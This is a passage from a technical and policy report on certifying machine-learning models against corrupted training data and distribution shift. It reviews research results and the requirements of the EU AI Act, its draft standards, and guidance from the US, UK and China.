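Suppose a model's average loss is 0.05 and its loss rises by 2 for every unit increase in a feature. Distance is measured by the squared change in the feature, the allowed average distance ρ is 0.01, and the penalty weight γ is 10. The adversary does best by raising the feature by 0.1, which adds 0.2 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.1. The average penalised loss is therefore 0.15, and adding γρ gives a limit of 0.25. This limit is exact, because raising the feature by 0.1 in every record uses the whole allowed distance and raises the average loss to 0.25. With γ = 20 the limit would still be valid, but it would be 0.30.

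The search for the worst change is easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, but a penalty that large restricts the method to small or moderate shifts. The search is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation instead. Training took five to ten times as long as usual. On MNIST, test accuracy stayed at 99% or more, and the condition that makes the search easy held for 98% of the training images.

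In Sinha and colleagues' plots, the certificate was close to the worst loss they could find when the level of robustness was near that reached in training. But the plots leave out the allowance for sampling error, which grows with the complexity of the model. The researchers say this allowance may make the limits too large for security-critical uses. Their version of the certificate for a particular set of test records doesn't need the allowance.

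Training for the worst case can make corrupted records more harmful. Suppose a typing error turns one patient's ten-day hospital stay into 100 days. Worst-case training also covers nearby distributions with more such patients, which gives the error extra influence. A robust estimator instead uses a nearby distribution without the outlier. The survey of distributionally robust optimisation notes that replacing the worst nearby distribution with the best one reproduces many estimators from robust statistics. An engineer who expects both corrupted training data and a later shift therefore needs to assume the best nearby distribution when correcting for the corruption and the worst when preparing for the shift.

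If a share of the new cases can be anything and the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case average loss is infinite, however small that share is. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) aims to make this problem solvable for continuous, unbounded data. It also calls the trade-off between robustness to shift and performance on the original distribution a fundamental challenge.

### Certificates for altered images

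Suppose a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter. If no image from the new scanner exactly matches one from the old, total variation and Hellinger distance are both 1, although the model may work as well as before. Wasserstein distance stays small because each image has changed only a little.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, certify accuracy without assuming that the model is smooth. Their procedure changes each image at random before classifying it, for example by shifting its colours. The randomly changed versions of two similar images overlap, so the model's average accuracy on them can't differ much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of average size ε lowers accuracy by at most erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the shift grows.

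Colour shifts are measured on a scale where adding 1 doubles the intensity. A scanner that raises the red in every image by 32% causes a shift of 0.4. With σ = 0.8, accuracy then falls by at most 20 percentage points, for example from 90% to 70%. The same limit holds if half of the images shift by 0.8 and the rest don't change, because the limit depends only on the average shift.

The certificate takes little compute because each prediction needs only one random change. Calculating it for CIFAR-10 at 99.9% confidence, from 100,000 samples, took about 25 seconds. A version that keeps one randomly chosen colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

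Kumar and colleagues also apply their theorem to poisoned training data. Some people slightly alter every photograph they publish so that nobody can use the images to train a model. A model trained on these images does well on other altered images but badly on clean ones. The change from altered to clean images is a distribution shift of limited size, so the theorem limits how far accuracy can fall. If σ is 0.4 and each image has moved by at most 0.1 in pixel space, accuracy on clean images is at most ten percentage points below accuracy on altered ones.

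This guarantee holds even if the adversary changes every training record, whereas a partition vote's guarantee would not. The clinic can calculate the guarantee without clean data by measuring accuracy on held-out altered images. But each change must be small, the labels must be right, and the adversary must alter each image independently. In the experiment, accuracy on clean and altered images stayed similar even when the changes were large, though the random noise reduced overall accuracy substantially.

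### Sampling error, noise and corruption together

A single distance can't easily describe several faults at once. If the average error in a set of recorded heights is 0.1 mm, rounding may have put every height off by 0.1 mm, or gross errors may have put one in 100 off by 10 mm. A Wasserstein limit that allows for the rounding errors must also allow for the gross errors, and it may be too conservative for both.

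*Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022), by Bennouna and Van Parys, treats three faults separately: error from a limited sample, noise that moves each record by a limited amount, and corruption that can change some records into anything. Their proof classes a record as corrupt only if it lies outside the range that noise could explain. A clinic could set one limit for measurement error and another for the share of its records that may be corrupt.

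Bennouna and Van Parys's approach resembles that of Rose and Oprea, who set separate limits on how many records can change and how far. Rose and Oprea certify single predictions, while Bennouna and Van Parys seek decisions that work well on average under the true distribution. Under both approaches, the user still has to choose the limits, and the clean data still have to come from the distribution that the clinic will encounter in use.

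### Experiments with shift, label noise and less data

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image data sets. They created three kinds of shift. In the first, a feature such as colour predicts the label in training but not in use. In the second, some kinds of image are rare in training, and in the third they are missing. They also varied the share of wrong labels and the size of the training set.

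No method was best under all conditions. Adding label noise left the methods' relative performance reasonably consistent, but the noise was uniform, so this may not extend to the clustered errors that Islam and colleagues found so damaging. Shrinking the training set changed the methods' relative performance, because hand-designed image alterations, such as random colour changes, then worked poorly. Pretraining on other images held up better, as did alterations that a network had learned from the data.

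Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how label noise can make a distribution shift more harmful. Suppose 990 of 1,000 training photographs show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and ten show a bird in the other habitat. A network can learn to recognise the birds, or it can learn the backgrounds, which is easier, and memorise the ten exceptions. If 25% of the labels are wrong, it has to memorise about 250 photographs if it learns the birds and about 255 if it learns the backgrounds. The noise therefore halves the advantage of learning the birds, from ten fewer photographs to memorise to five.

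In general, the advantage is *n*(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) records, where *n* is the number of records, γ is the share whose background matches the bird, and η is the share with wrong labels. Qiao and Low prove that when a linear model has far more parameters than records, a small advantage leads training to favour the background. More data increases the advantage, so scarce data makes both the matching backgrounds and the wrong labels more harmful.

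They then tested methods designed to resist shifts by training on data from several environments, such as different camera sites. GroupDRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates on the environment with the highest loss. IRM and V-REx penalise models for relying on patterns that differ between environments. On artificially coloured digits, IRM and V-REx did much better than ordinary training as label noise increased, because they memorised fewer wrong labels.

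This advantage mostly disappeared on photographs. The task was either to tell waterbirds from landbirds or to recognise blond hair. The table shows accuracy on the group where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land, before and after the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training examples. In the "groups known" versions, each group was its own environment.

| Training method | Birds, two environments | Birds, groups known | Faces, two environments | Faces, groups known |
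|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% → 64.6% | 86.7% → 61.4% | 71.7% → 65.4% | 88.1% → 63.1% |
| GroupDRO | 82.6% → 65.6% | 84.9% → 61.9% | 71.9% → 61.7% | 87.6% → 63.0% |
| IRM | 78.5% → 63.3% | 87.0% → 58.8% | 75.4% → 62.4% | 88.0% → 59.3% |
| V-REx | 78.3% → 66.6% | 87.4% → 59.2% | 73.9% → 69.9% | 89.3% → 60.2% |

With noisy labels, V-REx beat ordinary training by two to five percentage points in the versions with two environments and did worse by two to three points in the others. IRM did worse than ordinary training in every version. On four other data sets, where the test images came from a new environment, the best method was Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, followed by ordinary training. Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining leaves less time to memorise wrong labels, and that real backgrounds may be harder to learn than the colour of a digit. Their two environments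 also differed by less than two percentage points in how often the misleading feature matched the label, and IRM and V-REx rely on such differences.

Many methods for noisy labels flag records with a high loss or unusual features. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) points out that correct records from an unfamiliar environment can look the same, which makes it hard to tell noise from shift. A clinic that discards flagged records could lose the few scans it has from another hospital. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites evidence that label noise sometimes helps by discouraging overfitting, but may strengthen misleading correlations when the shift is large.

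Benchmarks have also become harder. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) trains models on three styles of image, with up to 80% of the labels wrong, and tests them on a fourth style. In one setting, half the labels are wrong and the errors favour similar classes, so a horse is more likely to be mislabelled "dog" than something unrelated.

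### From synthetic faults to natural shifts

These experiments give little reason to expect robustness to synthetic faults to carry over to natural shifts. The success of IRM and V-REx on coloured digits did not predict their results on photographs. When Wiles and colleagues tested models on kinds of image missing from training, pretraining worked best on the synthetic data sets but not on tumour images from new hospitals or wildlife photographs from new locations. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simpler data sets but harmful on the tumour images.

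Even a small change in the task can affect whether a method works. Some methods failed when Wiles and colleagues asked models to recognise shapes in unseen colours, but every method was almost perfect when they asked for the colours of unseen shapes instead. A test with synthetic faults is therefore most informative when it copies the change that the operator expects.

None of these experiments measured certified radii, so they don't show whether models with larger radii perform better under shift. There is no general reason why they should. A learner that always answers "benign" has an unlimited radius, but its error rate rises as the share of malignant scans increases.

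### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives an example in which all the squares in the training data are red, all the ellipses are yellow and all the hearts are blue. The label could depend on shape or colour, and both rules fit every record. Now suppose all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common in use. The rules disagree on six of them, such as a red ellipse.

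Any answer a model gives for a red ellipse is wrong under at least one of the two rules. Its error rates under the two rules therefore add up to at least 6/9, so its error is at least 33% under one of them. More training data wouldn't help, and neither would unlabelled images from the new distribution, because they look the same under either rule. Wiles and colleagues always included at least one training image that broke the pattern, because otherwise the right label is not well defined.

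One correctly labelled red ellipse is enough to decide between these two rules, but the decision then depends entirely on that record. If an adversary flips its label, the data will support the wrong rule. In the example with 1,000 birds, flipping the labels of the ten exceptions would corrupt only 1% of the records, but the background would then match every label, and no evidence would remain that the background doesn't matter. Mostly correct data can therefore be useless for predicting what happens after a shift.

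Certificates based on distance avoid the impossibility by assuming a limit on the shift. In the example with shapes, only a third of the new cases belong to combinations seen in training, so the total variation distance is at least 2/3 and the bound on the error is weak. Sinha and colleagues' classification method and Kumar and colleagues' certificates also assume that an image keeps its label when it is altered. That is reasonable for a change in brightness, but a small change to a medical scan could add or remove a tumour and so change the correct label.

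Researchers who favour these certificates can reply that a conditional guarantee is still useful. If the clinic tolerates an error of 25% and the test error is 10%, it can calculate that the model stays acceptable up to a total variation distance of 0.15. A corruption budget also rests on an assumption, and an explicit limit is easier to challenge than an unstated belief that nothing will change.

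This reply is weak because the distance is hard to measure. The clinic can count how many of its new patients are over 70, but this gives only a minimum for the distance, since something it didn't count may have changed too. The clinic can therefore show more easily that a shift is too large than that it is small enough, and it has to keep checking while the system is in use. If only the class frequencies change, Weber and colleagues' distance can be calculated from those frequencies alone. They say that estimating it for changes in images remains largely an open problem. Kumar and colleagues say that their distances, which they fix in advance, may not suit more complicated changes, such as those in weather, facial expressions or users' preferences.

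## What the European AI Act and its draft standards require

Someone has to choose the corruption budgets and the limits on distribution shift. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to deal with most of the faults discussed so far, but it sets no values for either. It leaves the detail to technical standards, most of which were still unfinished in December 2026.

The strictest duties concern high-risk systems and fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or because it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that an independent body must check before sale. Software that sorts scans into benign and malignant would normally be high-risk for the second reason, so the company that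 supplies it to the clinic would have to meet the requirements.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The Act works like other EU laws on product safety. It states essential requirements in general terms, and the Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn them into technical specifications. For AI, a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the specifications. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks that it meets the Act's requirements before citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

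A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard matches its clauses to the law. Providers may instead show compliance in some other way, but then they have to make the whole case themselves.

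The next step is the conformity assessment, and who carries it out depends on the system. For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit, providers assess their own systems under the 2024 text, whether or not they follow a standard. Nobody outside the company has to check the training data before sale, though an authority can demand access to it later. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the assessment themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

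Medical devices go through the assessment required by medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For diagnostic software, this usually involves a notified body, which can inspect the training data where necessary and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

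Notified bodies issue documents that EU law also calls certificates, which record a decision that a system meets the legal requirements. Neither these documents nor the presumption of conformity proves that any prediction would stay the same if a given number of training records were wrong.

### What Article 10 requires of data

Article 10 requires the data used for training, tuning and testing to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" in view of the system's intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal required representative, error-free and complete data without these qualifiers. Hardly any large data set could have met that requirement, since even widely used test sets contain wrong labels.

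The qualifiers make the requirement achievable but hard to measure. Suppose the clinic's supplier has 50,000 training scans and estimates from a random sample that 270 labels are wrong. Article 10 doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. A regulator would presumably ask how hard it would be to find the remaining errors and what harm they could do in a cancer test. The supplier doesn't have to state an upper limit on the number of wrong labels, but anyone using a certificate needs that limit.

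Article 10 also requires the provider's data management practices to cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the data are supposed to measure. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and determine how to fill them. Meeting these duties produces much the same record of good process that helps to justify a corruption budget.

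Article 10 also covers distribution shift, without using the term. Data sets must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, "to the extent required by the intended purpose". Under a separate article, a system is presumed to meet this requirement if its provider trained and tested it on data from that setting. A supplier could rely on this presumption by training and testing on scans from the kind of hospital it sells to, without calculating any distance between distributions.

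### What Article 15 requires of the system

Under Article 15, high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy figures and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act does not define an appropriate level, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

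Under Article 15, robustness means being "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. A backup system that takes over when the main one fails can count towards robustness, although it has nothing to do with training data. Wrong training labels fit more naturally under Article 10. But if a system keeps learning after it is sold, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into its inputs.

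The Act treats data poisoning as a cybersecurity matter. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data. The same list covers attacks on pretrained components, altered inputs, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

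"Where appropriate" qualifies only the particular measures, not the general duty. A supplier that trains only on scans from its own locked archive might argue that it needs few measures against poisoning, but it would still have to show that the system resists attack. A supplier that collects images from the web could hardly make that argument. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders. A radiologist who deliberately mislabels scans she has permission to label is not obviously an unauthorised third party, yet her flips would count under every certificate against label flips.

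| Fault | Provision | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels or values caused by error | Article 10(3) | "to the best extent possible" |
| Missing values | Article 10(3) | "to the best extent possible" |
| Too few suitable records | Article 10(2) and (3) | "sufficiently representative" |
| Data unlike those met in use | Article 10(4) | "to the extent required by the intended purpose" |
| Biased outputs that return as inputs | Article 15(4) | "as far as possible" |
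| Data poisoning | Article 15(5) | "where appropriate" |

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to setting an acceptance criterion. It requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The clinic's supplier could require that at least 85% of test scans be classified correctly and provably stay so if up to five training labels are wrong. Certified accuracy would be a legitimate metric for this. The supplier could also choose a much weaker test, such as 85% accuracy after one well-known attack, and nothing in the Act favours either test.

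The supplier must document whatever it chooses. The technical file must describe the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures and the cleaning methods, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is the draft standard meant to support Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its stated scope repeats the Act's list of attacks, including the words "where appropriate", and includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal.

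Three clauses in the table of contents are relevant to data poisoning. Clause 10.1 covers measures against it, with a subclause each for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Clause 11.4 covers testing for resistance to poisoning, and clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. Clauses 11.4 and 11.9 are both short, since the clause after each starts on the same page. The section on altered inputs has a separate heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. Clause 11.4 has no such heading, though its text may still cover those assumptions.

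The free sample of the draft ends among the definitions, before any of these clauses, so it doesn't show whether clause 11.9 sets a numerical threshold, names a type of test or leaves both to the provider. In Finland, people who registered could read and comment on the full draft until 9 July 2026, according to the standards body SFS.

According to the draft's introduction, AI security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, a provider could argue that it can't afford to train hundreds of networks for a partition vote. The draft also states that it doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. This is compatible with certificates, which cover only the attacks in their threat model, but it means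 that a provider can follow the standard without a proof.

The draft's definitions also differ from those in the research literature. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system looks up during use, such as documents that a chatbot retrieves before answering. No training-data certificate covers such tampering. Tampering with a pretrained model counts as model poisoning, which has its own clause. A supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model and certifies it against faults in the fine-tuning data would therefore have addressed only part of the list.

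The kind of measure closest to a certified defence is "control", which the draft defines as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. A partition vote limits the consequences of bad records, and its certificate gives the number of bad records up to which the limit holds. Filtering out suspicious records would count as detection or prevention, and most filters provide no such number.

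The draft's definition of data poisoning also requires an attacker, so it excludes honest labelling mistakes. According to the introduction, the standard does not replace the requirements on data governance. A different draft covers those requirements.

### The drafts on data sets, accuracy and robustness

The draft standard for data sets is prEN 18284. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and a method for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct training, validation and test data are. A limit on wrong labels could appear under correctness, but the summary doesn't mention any limits. Work on the draft began in September 2024, according to the project list in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN.

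The accuracy and robustness drafts are harder to trace because the committee has rearranged them. It originally planned one standard, the AI trustworthiness framework, to meet five of the Commission's requests, which StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists as logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It then divided the framework into parts under the number prEN 18229. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that, in May 2025, Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness together.

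That is no longer the plan. In July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists no draft for either.

The old title still appears in places, including one of DIN's entries, which calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that is only about transparency. The German edition of that draft, dated January 2027, probably contains no robustness tests.

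A standard on robustness is harder to write than one on logging, because robustness means little until someone specifies the fault. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes this argument about the AI Act and separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, from "robustness to what", the changes that the system must withstand. For training data, the threat model specifies those changes. The right tests then depend on the use, the data and the model. The paper notes that the Commission, in its request, recognises that providers need at least a range of technical options. The standards planned at the time were meant to cover all sectors and did not yet offer that detail, so the paper proposes adding further layers for particular contexts.

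### The timetable in December 2026

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The supplier of the clinic's software would normally have until 2 August 2028.

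By autumn 2026, only one standard in the set had been cited in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act and says that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for tasks such as testing and data management. A provider can therefore be presumed to have a proper system for handling labels, but not yet to have good enough labels or a model that withstands bad ones.

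| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | 10 | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Project begun 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |

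iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence*, listed 12 January 2027 as the draft's publication date. Publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to review the standard and cite it.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025 that aimed to have the delayed standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC's members would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address any comments in the next version. A reviewer who objected to the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 might therefore see no change until the second edition.

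The robustness part has missed that target and may miss the next one too. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, a robustness draft would have to go out for comment around the end of 2026 to be cited before December 2027. If the standard is late, the legal duties still apply on the new dates, and providers will have to demonstrate robustness without a presumption of conformity unless the Commission adopts common specifications.

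Speed has also made the process more controversial. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards organisations work on AI (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Spanish guidance in the meantime

Some national authorities have published interim guidance. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives practical recommendations for use until the harmonised standards are available. It is not legally binding, and following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity, but it can help providers organise their evidence, particularly if they will assess their own systems.

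The guide was written before the EU approved the Digital Omnibus, and some of its advice is already out of date. It directs readers to prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness, but that number now belongs to the transparency standard. Parts 4 and 5 now cover accuracy and robustness.

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* includes a self-assessment questionnaire and annexes on access policies and staff training. The annex on access has separate advice for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Limits on who can edit the training labels would help a provider justify assuming a small corruption budget.

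## What other governments and safety regulators require

Outside the AI Act, most official guidance on training data is voluntary and sets no numbers. It advises developers to record where their data came from, test their models and watch for changes once a system is in use. China tells developers how many training records to inspect, but the inspection is for prohibited content, not wrong labels.

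### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that adopt it should show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far its results hold outside the conditions in which it was developed, and monitor it in use. The framework lists data poisoning as a common security concern. Each organisation chooses its own metrics and thresholds, so a supplier may use certified accuracy or leave it out.

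NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST describes as voluntary guidance, is more technical. It classifies attacks on machine-learning systems, including poisoning. According to the OECD's policy database, it pairs each class of attack with mitigations and assesses their limits. The mitigations for poisoning include certified defences such as partition votes and randomised smoothing, but it does not specify what certified radius a cancer test should have.

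Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* lists a trade-off between security and accuracy among the challenges. Partition votes are an example, since splitting the data into more parts lowers accuracy.

*AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives more practical advice. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The information sheet has no legal force either. CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it, in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

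The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises the sheet's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The agencies recommend provenance records, digital signatures and cryptographic hashes to counter the first two risks. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.

If the clinic signs its label file on the day the radiologists finish, anyone who later flips a label will invalidate the signature. The clinic can therefore justify a corruption budget close to zero for tampering after that day. The signature doesn't show that the labels were right when the clinic signed them. If the radiologists mislabelled 5% of the scans, the signed file will still contain those errors.

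Data drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The clinic can learn from monitoring that patients over 70 now account for half of its scans, up from 30%. The clinic still has to decide how large a change justifies retraining, because the sheet sets no threshold.

### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements, which bind only organisations that choose to follow the code, and "should" for recommendations. The government wrote it partly as the basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards organisation.

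ETSI published a first version of *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) in April 2025 and adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't make it compulsory for companies. It is also not one of the harmonised standards for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. The UK plans to update its code to match the standard, according to Wired-Gov.

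The table shows which of ETSI's provisions on training data and monitoring are requirements.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Consider data poisoning when modelling threats |
| Faulty data | Check and clean data, and repeat this when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning | |
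| Public training data | Document how the developer obtained the data, where they came from and how the model uses them | Record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time |
| Testing | Test every released model as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers |
| Updates | | Test a major update as if it were a new model |
| Changes in use | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour, such as that caused by drift or poisoning |

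The standard defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, so developers must design systems to withstand it, but it doesn't specify how many bad records a system must withstand. A supplier with a certificate against five label flips and a supplier that has tested a single known attack could both claim to comply. The organisation running a system may also consider the cost of controls and its own tolerance for risk when choosing them.

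The definition of poisoning covers malicious data that someone introduces into a training set. It is unclear whether the definition also covers an attacker who deletes the clinic's few scans from an unusual group of patients, since that attacker adds no data. Levine and Feizi's certificate covers both deletions and insertions. The definition excludes honest mistakes, but the duty to clean data covers them, because the standard defines cleaning to include removing errors and inconsistencies.

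The provision on public data warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The records of web addresses and dates are meant to let developers check whether a reported attack affected their data.

A developer could also use these records to set a corruption budget. Suppose a website's operator reports that attackers controlled the site for three days, and the developer logged eight training images from it during that time. If the attackers added all eight, a prediction certified against eight insertions and deletions would have been the same without them, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the model for that prediction. If the attackers replaced eight genuine images, the certificate has to cover 16 changes, because each replacement counts as two. The standard doesn't mention this use, but a developer who records sources and dates as it recommends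 could do the calculation.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) surveys defences and sets no requirements. Its main table lists better data quality, data cleaning and blocking among the mitigations for poisoning. It lists "robustness evaluation" only under evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model.

According to the survey, poisoning is easy to detect in testing if the data distribution is stable, the developer rarely updates the model, and the test set is large and representative. For attacks on a subset of cases, the survey suggests measuring accuracy separately for each class. This can work against an attacker who wants to make a spam filter useless, but is unlikely to work against one who wants to change a single patient's diagnosis, because one wrong answer hardly affects a class's accuracy.

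The survey also connects poisoning with distribution shift. Spam filters and malware scanners need frequent updates because the messages and programs they examine keep changing. Each update needs new training data that the developer can trust, but frequent updates leave less time to inspect the data and give attackers more chances to poison it.

### British defence projects

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, has more force than the code. The ministry calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Actions marked "must" are compulsory for defence projects, and the ministry's teams have to hold suppliers to the same level of confidence. But the cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't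 yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

Under JSP 936, a project team whose analysis shows that data may be sparse or missing should set requirements for reducing the problem throughout development. The system's design must also protect against the failures the team identified in its hazard analysis, which may include poor handling of such data.

Teams must produce separate data for training, testing and independent verification. The developers use the test data to decide when the model is good enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result. This prevents developers from choosing a model because it happened to do well on the final test, but it is difficult when data are scarce. If a project has 100 records and reserves 20 for verification, even a perfect score shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 14%.

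Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and accuracy includes the labels. The ministry sets no maximum share of wrong labels. "Balanced" means suited to the model, so a rare class may need more examples than its real frequency would provide. Adding them can create a deliberate distribution shift. If one patient in 50 has a malignant tumour but half of the training scans show one, the total variation distance between the training data and the data in use is at least 0.48. An auditor who calculated only that distance would reject a reasonable choice of training data.

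Teams must record the provenance of data from collection until the system ingests them, partly to ensure that an adversary hasn't planted vulnerabilities in them. Provenance records alone can't ensure this, because a trusted source may unknowingly supply bad data. Security analyses must also cover the data used to develop the system, because poisoned data can make it behave unsafely.

After an update, such as training on new data, teams must test both old and new behaviour. These tests can reveal that a model has forgotten an old vehicle while learning to recognise a new one. Teams must also monitor the operating environment and the system's performance as often as the context requires.

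The policy allows different standards of proof for different systems. A guarantee of average accuracy may be enough for systems that can tolerate individual errors as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. Where AI replaces people or older technology, a team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. If too much uncertainty remains, the ministry must not adopt the AI. None of these tests involves a corruption budget.

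The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook to support the policy. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook recommends data cards and system cards, which document the data, the risks and the setting in which the system will operate. The cards would be a natural place to state a corruption budget and the reasons for it.

### China's sampling quotas

China's rules for training data include numerical requirements. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published TC260-003, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers that have to register a service with the authorities assess it against these requirements and submit the results, so the document has more practical force than its status as a technical document suggests. A national standard that largely follows TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, took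 effect on 1 November 2025. It is recommended, not mandatory.

TC260-003 sets these limits for training data:

- Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It checks again after collection.
- In the final assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen records, and at least 96% must pass.
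- The provider also uses keywords, classifiers or other tools to inspect at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must pass.

A record fails if it contains prohibited content, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination or material that infringes other people's rights. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" would pass, so meeting the quotas doesn't show that the number of wrong labels is within a certificate's limit.

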